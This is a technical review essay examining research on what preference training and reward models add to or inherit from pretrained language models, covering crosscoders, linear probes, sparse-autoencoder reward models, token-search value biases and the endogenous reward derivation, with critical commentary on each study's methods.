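
A crosscoder can easily report a feature as new when the old network already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces this error to the usual training penalty, which grows with the total length of each active feature's two vectors, one per network. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the old network and 1 in the new one, and the penalty is 0.8 times the length. Minimising (0.3 − a)² + 0.8a gives a length of a = 0 for the old network, and minimising (1 − b)² + 0.8b gives b = 0.6 for the new one. Because a is 0, the crosscoder reports the feature as new.

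The same penalty also does not favor one common feature over two separate copies. A feature with two vectors of length 1 incurs exactly the same penalty as an "old" feature and a "new" feature with one such vector each. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a supposedly old-only and a supposedly new-only feature pointing in the same direction.

They compared the pretrained Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13. To check each supposedly new feature, they took its vector in the chat model, found the multiple of it that best fitted the pretrained model's hidden states, and divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They applied the test separately to what the crosscoder had reconstructed and what it had missed, to tell which of the two faults was responsible.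 Most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features from the standard crosscoder were affected.

Replacing the length penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once largely fixed the problem, because duplicate features use up places under that limit. The features that remained were more convincing. Some respond to false information, some to personal questions put to the model, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. Post-training therefore seems to add features that the pretrained network lacks at that layer, and a few of them are close to what annotators care about. However, Gemma's chat version is a text generator, not a reward model, so the result doesn't show what a scoring objective would add.

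### Six kinds of preference training

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses probes and crosscoders to compare six methods of preference training on three networks. The models it calls "base" are public instruction-tuned versions, so its results don't cover networks that have only been pretrained. All six methods produce models that generate text. The researchers trained each model with LoRA on a version of UltraFeedback, then trained a new linear probe at every layer on difference vectors. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

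| Method | What it learns from | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | SmolLM3-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 84.4 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| KTO | single replies labelled good or bad | 95.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| GRPO | rewards compared across several replies to a prompt | 94.6 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| PPO | a reward for each reply | 84.7 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| SimPO | pairs, without a reference model | 84.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 |
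| DPO | pairs, with a reference model | 80.3 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| ORPO | pairs, plus ordinary supervised training | 78.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

KTO and GRPO made preference easier to read with a linear rule in all three networks. PPO and SimPO left linear readability unchanged, while DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. If the figures are right, preference training has no single effect on linear readability. The reported changes are also much larger than the differences of at most 2.1 points that Galatolo and Beloucif found between pretrained and preference-trained models.

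There are reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Accuracy before training is already 77–89%, compared with 60–63% for Galatolo and Beloucif's probes on UltraFeedback and an average of 75% for Razin and colleagues' fully trained reward models. Differences between versions of the dataset may explain part of the gap. But the researchers also entered each difference vector twice, with opposite signs, then split the data into five parts for cross-validation, and they don't mention keeping the two copies together. If the split was random, about 80% of the test rows would have their mirror images in the training data, the same leak that inflated Kirin's early results.

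They also probed each trained model on its own method's version of UltraFeedback but report only one "before" figure per network. KTO's version contains separately labelled replies instead of pairs, and they don't explain how they formed difference vectors from them. Some of KTO's lead may therefore come from easier test data. Probing the untrained networks on every version would show whether it does. GRPO's lead over PPO is more credible because both used the same version.

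Probe accuracy and reply quality also changed independently. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores replies out of ten, ORPO cut Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12, while probe accuracy fell by only six points. KTO raised probe accuracy by eleven points but left the MT-Bench average almost unchanged at 6.31. SimPO gave Llama its highest MT-Bench average, 6.62, without changing probe accuracy. A network can evidently contain information about preference that a probe can read without using it to write good replies.

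The crosscoder analysis showed that every method kept most of the original features. The researchers attribute DPO's lower probe accuracy to features that training had rotated, and ORPO's to features that it had weakened. Rotation alone can't explain DPO's result, because a newly trained probe would fit the features' new directions. Accuracy falls only if features rotate relative to one another and start to overlap.

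The counts of old and new features are even less reliable. The paper classifies features by the new vector's share of the combined length, |b| / (|a| + |b|), which is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, the cut-off for a feature found only in the trained model is exactly 0.5, so an old feature that grew slightly counts as new. Other choices favour finding common features. The design forces 6% of the dictionary to be common to both networks. Only 3–6% of the dictionary was still in use at the end of training, so nearly all the surviving features could belong to that forced 6%.

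### Probing finished reward models trait by trait

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model, remove its head, and train a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state to recognise whether a single reply is harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose. Repeating this with the model before reward training shows whether that training made these traits easier for a linear classifier to detect.

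GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built on the instruction-tuned Llama, averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the benchmark, compared with 75.2% for the Llama baseline. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states. However, nearly all the solid evidence comes from one trait, harmlessness, on which the reward model scored 90.9% and the baseline 80.4%. On the other five traits, the gain was between 2.0 and 4.8 points.

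Those smaller gains may mean very little. Five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity, as we would expect if the classifiers always chose the more common label. GPM scored 91.1% and 82.2% on the same traits, so it is probably doing no better than that. On harmlessness, however, both GPM and the baseline scored far above the lowest scores of 54.5%.

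The paper is also unclear about whether the baselines had reward training. It introduces them as models that "have been trained as reward models using preference data", but discusses Llama's score as though it came from before such training. If it did, the ten-point difference on harmlessness is good evidence that reward training sharpens the distinction between harmful and harmless replies, even in a network that had already learned to refuse. Otherwise, the difference is between two reward models with different training data.

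### Reward models built on sparse features

Another approach is to restrict a reward model to features the model already has and measure how well it does. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* introduces SARM, which trains an autoencoder on ordinary web text at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and discards the layers above. It then freezes the part of the autoencoder that computes feature strengths and trains a linear head on those strengths with 80,000 preference pairs. A SARM built from half of an 8B network scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's full 8B reward model.

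SARM also trains the layers below the autoencoder, which weakens this apparently strong support for selection. The dictionary stays fixed, but the hidden states that enter it change, so the third term of the decomposition can still grow. A feature that detected insults in the original network may come to detect something else. The researchers named the features from texts that activated them after reward training, so we can't tell from the names whether the features kept their original meanings.

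In an ablation, replacing the old dictionary with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. This suggests that features learned from web text contributed about five points, though trained layers and an initially random layer achieved most of the score without them. The paper doesn't specify whether the random layer stayed frozen, which affects how fair the comparison is.

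SARM also qualifies the finding that Skywork's preference gap forms late. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.9 with all 28 layers, 62.5 when cut after layer 14, and only 36.2 when cut after layer 7. Half the network is enough when training can adapt it, so Skywork's gap probably forms late because of where the head was attached, not because the judgement requires that much computation.

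Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, test reuse more directly by keeping the whole network frozen, so D′ equals D and only the first two terms of the decomposition remain. They select the 128 autoencoder features that are active more often on preferred replies than on rejected ones, and the 128 that are active more often on rejected replies. Then they measure how far the hidden state extends along each feature's direction and train a small head on the resulting 256 numbers, using about 1,000 labelled pairs. All three networks they test are instruction-tuned, but the autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B come from the pretrained versions.

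On the Llama network, this reward model was more accurate on a red-teaming dataset than the other methods tested, including ones that fine-tuned the network with LoRA on the same labels. Directions that an autoencoder learned from a pretrained model can therefore support a competitive reward model, at least with few labels and on a task where one reply is usually harmful. But the reward model's head has a hidden layer, so it isn't a strictly linear readout of those directions.

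The selected features turn out to matter less than the method suggests. These are the accuracies on Gemma 2 9B, whose dictionary comes from the instruction-tuned version:

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Complete hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

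Directions chosen by preference beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, and the full hidden state did as well as the chosen directions or slightly better. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected features are more robust because assistants trained on data filtered with them scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher, but those margins are small. If random directions do nearly as well, information about safety and truthfulness must be spread widely through the frozen hidden states. A reward head could then use that information well without depending on any particular set of existing features.

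## What reward models inherit from their base models

Studies of a reward model's features leave open how much its scores depend on its base model. Another test is to train base models from different developers on the same preference pairs and compare how they score replies. The scores should be similar if the pairs alone determine them, but any initial differences between the base models may partly survive training.

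### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, about 256,000 tokens for a model built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3. This ranks every possible one-token answer, so the results don't depend on which replies the researchers thought to test.

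One study compared how ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, ranked tokens. Models with the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, but leaderboard rank predicted the similarity far better (a regression weight of 0.69, against 0.05 for base model). The two influences are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models were all large Gemma models and the next six were all built on Llama.

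### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference between two of the ten reward models. The same developer trained both on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

To measure such differences, they used two word lists that psychologists had compiled. The Big Two dictionary contains words for agency, which means pursuing one's own goals ("success", "ability"), and for communion, which means forming and keeping relationships ("family", "friendship"). The second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They ran the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared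 the median rank of each kind of word.

As answers to what the best thing is, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based reward models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed two bell curves of equal width, a rank drawn at random from the higher group would be above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

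The reversal matters because a reward model that simply scored some words higher than others would do so regardless of the question. Of the five moral foundations, only care reversed in the same way. Words for authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the families for both kinds of question, so those differences may have little to do with what the reward models treat as good.

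The Llama-based reward models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

### The same split before preference training

Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in the language models themselves, using the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words in Gemma, and the pattern again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed this. This experiment is the study's only direct evidence about purely pretrained models, since the others use instruction-tuned models or reward models.

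They also compared the models by treating the difference between them as a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises an assistant for drifting away from the model it started as. If π₁ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training on a reward r is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives

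r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. DPO applies this formula to one model before and after training. Christian and colleagues applied it to two separate models, asking in effect what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Some such reward exists for any two models that give every reply a non-zero probability, so its existence doesn't show that either model has preferences. The interest lies in which words it ranks highest and lowest.

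The plain log ratio turned out to be a poor guide, because it gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a hundred million. The log ratio is 9.2. A word whose probability rises from 5% to 50% gets only 2.3, though it changes the answers far more. They therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

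score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The word now scores 0.63 and the symbol almost zero.

To check the weighted score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and tested whether eight measures could recover them. The weighted score did as well as any. Weighting by the second model's probability alone worked equally well, but weighting by the average has the advantage that swapping the two models only reverses the ranking.

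Between the small instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, the weighted score favoured Llama most on the token "Freedom" and Gemma most on the double asterisk that begins bold type and "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The weighted score measures where two models' answers differ, including in formatting such as the asterisks, and is no longer strictly the reward in the formula.

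### Identical training from different starting points

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models. For a controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT. They used the same data, Bradley–Terry loss, LoRA settings and learning rate for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on every copy.

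With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. The models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising words such as "choice" and lowering "neighbors", and the Llama-based one raising "families" and lowering "accuracy". By then, the ranking of the whole vocabulary had also largely settled. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing because training had stopped changing one-word scores in general, rather than because these values were unusually resistant.

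In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Every run made two passes through its data, so larger datasets also meant more training steps, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps.

Reward models from a third family, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the other two families did not close after 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also tested the reward models that Yang and colleagues had released, which had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a large gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based versions. That result is weaker evidence about the effect of more data than it seems, because Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss keeps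 the hidden states close to the original ones and may therefore preserve the bias.

### How far the inheritance goes

The controlled runs differed only in their starting network, so something in that network must have affected the final scores. Whatever the reward model inherits is in the layers below the reward head. The base model's probabilities can't simply have carried over, because the head replaces the output layer that produces them and reads the hidden state after the answer, not the earlier one used to predict it.

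A difference between a reward model's scores for "love" and "freedom" may not reflect a preference. Ordinary preference pairs seldom compare the two, so the scores depend barely on the labels and mostly on the network's features. Similarly, Li, Fan and colleagues' heads favoured short replies on one frozen network and long replies on another, and few people would call that an inherited opinion about length.

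The match with the pretrained models' probabilities makes an evaluative explanation more plausible for agency and communion. If the reward models' scores came only from accidental similarities between features, there would be no particular reason for them to be higher for answers that the pretrained models give higher probability. But with only two model families, the directions could match by chance half the time. Qwen could have provided an independent check, but the paper reports only the Qwen reward models' scores, not the probabilities that the Qwen language model assigns to the same words.

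The study therefore gives moderate support to one part of the selection view, that preference training starts from structure that already relates to what is good. It counts against the stronger claim that every pretrained model already encodes the same human preference. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all did, training them on identical pairs should have produced similar rankings.

The families also have much in common. Communion words outnumber agency words at the top of both rankings. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues had the ten reward models rank several thousand people, things and concepts, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55. The reward models agreed less with an unrepresentative group of people who had voted on the same items on a public website, with an average correlation of 0.29. Similar pretraining text could explain the agreement among the reward models,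 but so could overlapping preference data.

One-word answers are a narrow test for models that normally score whole replies. Searches for longer high-scoring answers gave broadly similar patterns but did not measure the gap between agency and communion. The controlled runs also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and full fine-tuning might erase more of the difference. The token search records only final scores, so it cannot show whether a single direction encodes a bias. A bias could instead pass from a pretrained model to a reward model through many features in many layers.

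### A reward in the next-token scores

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues use a different argument to reach a much stronger conclusion about what pretraining provides. They derive a reward, which they call the endogenous reward, from any model trained to predict the next token. Their derivation uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert seems to be pursuing.

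For the text so far, s, and a possible next token, a, a language model produces a number f(s, a), called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. If V(s) is the logarithm of that sum, then

log π(a | s) = f(s, a) − V(s)

The version of inverse reinforcement learning that they use looks for a function Q(s, a), which represents the reward for choosing a now plus the value of the position it leads to. It picks the Q that makes the expert's choices most probable, using the same formula for probabilities. Next-token training picks logits in exactly this way, with the training text in the role of the expert, so the logits can serve as Q. Subtracting the value of the next position, s′, leaves the reward for one token:

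r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When one adds this up over a reply, each V cancels against the next, and only the first remains (the value after the end is zero):

r(reply) = log π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so the endogenous reward is higher for whichever of two replies the model is more likely to write.

The algebra is correct, but it would apply equally to a table that records how often each word follows another. Interpreting the resulting reward as a measure of quality depends on the assumption that the text came from a good expert. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal demonstrations among the conditions of the proof. Carefully written answers might come close to meeting this condition, but web text doesn't. It contains much spam, abuse and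 error, and a bad reply that is common there has a high endogenous reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues also bound how far the preferences implied by this reward can differ from the true ones. At a temperature of 1, the bound is half the reply's length in tokens times the model's largest error in log probability. For a 200-token reply, an error of 0.01 already makes the bound 1, which is the largest difference possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

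### Results on RM-Bench

The main test used RM-Bench, where formatting favours the wrong answer in the hard comparisons. The endogenous reward and the two prompted methods in the table all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Asking whether a reply is good | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
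| Asking which of two replies is better | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward matched Skywork's trained reward model without any preference training. But it was derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to make preferred replies more likely, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining. The endogenous reward also did no better than chance on hard comparisons, which suggests that much of its success elsewhere comes from formatting that chatbots tend to use.

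The scores don't quite test the derived reward either, because Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that earlier ones influence what follows. On RM-Bench the weight falls by 7% with each token until it reaches 3% of its initial value at about the 50th token, so the opening of a reply determines most of its score. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes V there without changing any probability, so the weighted score depends partly on numbers that next-token training does not determine.

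In another experiment, reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The paper reports no control with a random reward, although a random reward produced most of the gain in Fan and colleagues' experiment with a different model.

### Probable replies and good replies

Using total log probability as a reward creates a bias toward short replies, because every extra token lowers the total. A 100-token reply with a probability of 0.5 per token scores about −69. A 150-token reply at 0.6 per token scores lower, about −77, even though its tokens are more probable.

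Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, avoid this by subtracting a baseline. They fine-tuned four purely pretrained models on 100,000 example answers and used

r = log π(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

where π_half is the same model halfway through that training. In their example, a mistaken multiplier in an overtime calculation got a low reward while most of the surrounding tokens were barely affected. The reward now measures what the second half of training on examples added, however, so it says little about what the pretrained model already contained.

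A baseline does not always remove the effect of length. *LaSeR* (2025) compared Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 32 attempts at a competition problem, and the log ratio of their probabilities rose with length in every attempt. Wrong solutions to such problems tend to be longer, so this bias would favour them. Earlier, Razin and colleagues found that rewards based on token probabilities also have the weakness of depending on exact wording.

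Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, build on the endogenous reward but object that it measures how likely a line of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. They also reward reasoning that agrees with sampled solutions whose final answers passed a check, which adds information that likelihood alone lacks. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained on its own endogenous reward could amplify biases from its training text.

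Probability and quality are somewhat related. People who label preference data tend to favour familiar text, and the reward models in the token search generally gave higher scores to common words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that this preference for common words may carry over from pretraining. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was clear in eight of ten reward models on the question about the worst thing, but in only two on the question about the best.

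Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, separate predictability from preference more directly. They gave language models pairs of short stories and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "A" and "B" as the better story. With length held fixed, the purely pretrained OLMo-2 7B favoured the story that was more predictable to it by only about 2.6 percentage points for an average pair. Mistral-7B, also purely pretrained, showed no clear preference. Both models could distinguish a story from the same words in scrambled order, so their answers weren't just random. Supervised and preference training made the two model families' own stories more predictable but hardly changed their preferences as judges, though with only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out a shift of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs.

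Li, Xu and colleagues count a model's answer to "Is this reply good?" as another case of the endogenous reward, since it is also the probability of a token. A single model can then give the same reply a high reward for being likely and a low one for being judged poor, which complicates the claim that next-token training defines one reward. The mathematics does not determine which reward is the model's preference.

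A reward head applies a single vector w to the hidden state at the last position. Neither a logit nor the log probability of a reply is a linear readout in this sense. Each logit is a linear function of the hidden state, but every word in the vocabulary has a different weight vector. The log probability of a reply also subtracts a nonlinear term at each position and sums the results over all positions. The last hidden state might contain a running total of how likely the reply was, or a judgement of its quality, but the endogenous reward would exist even if it contained neither.
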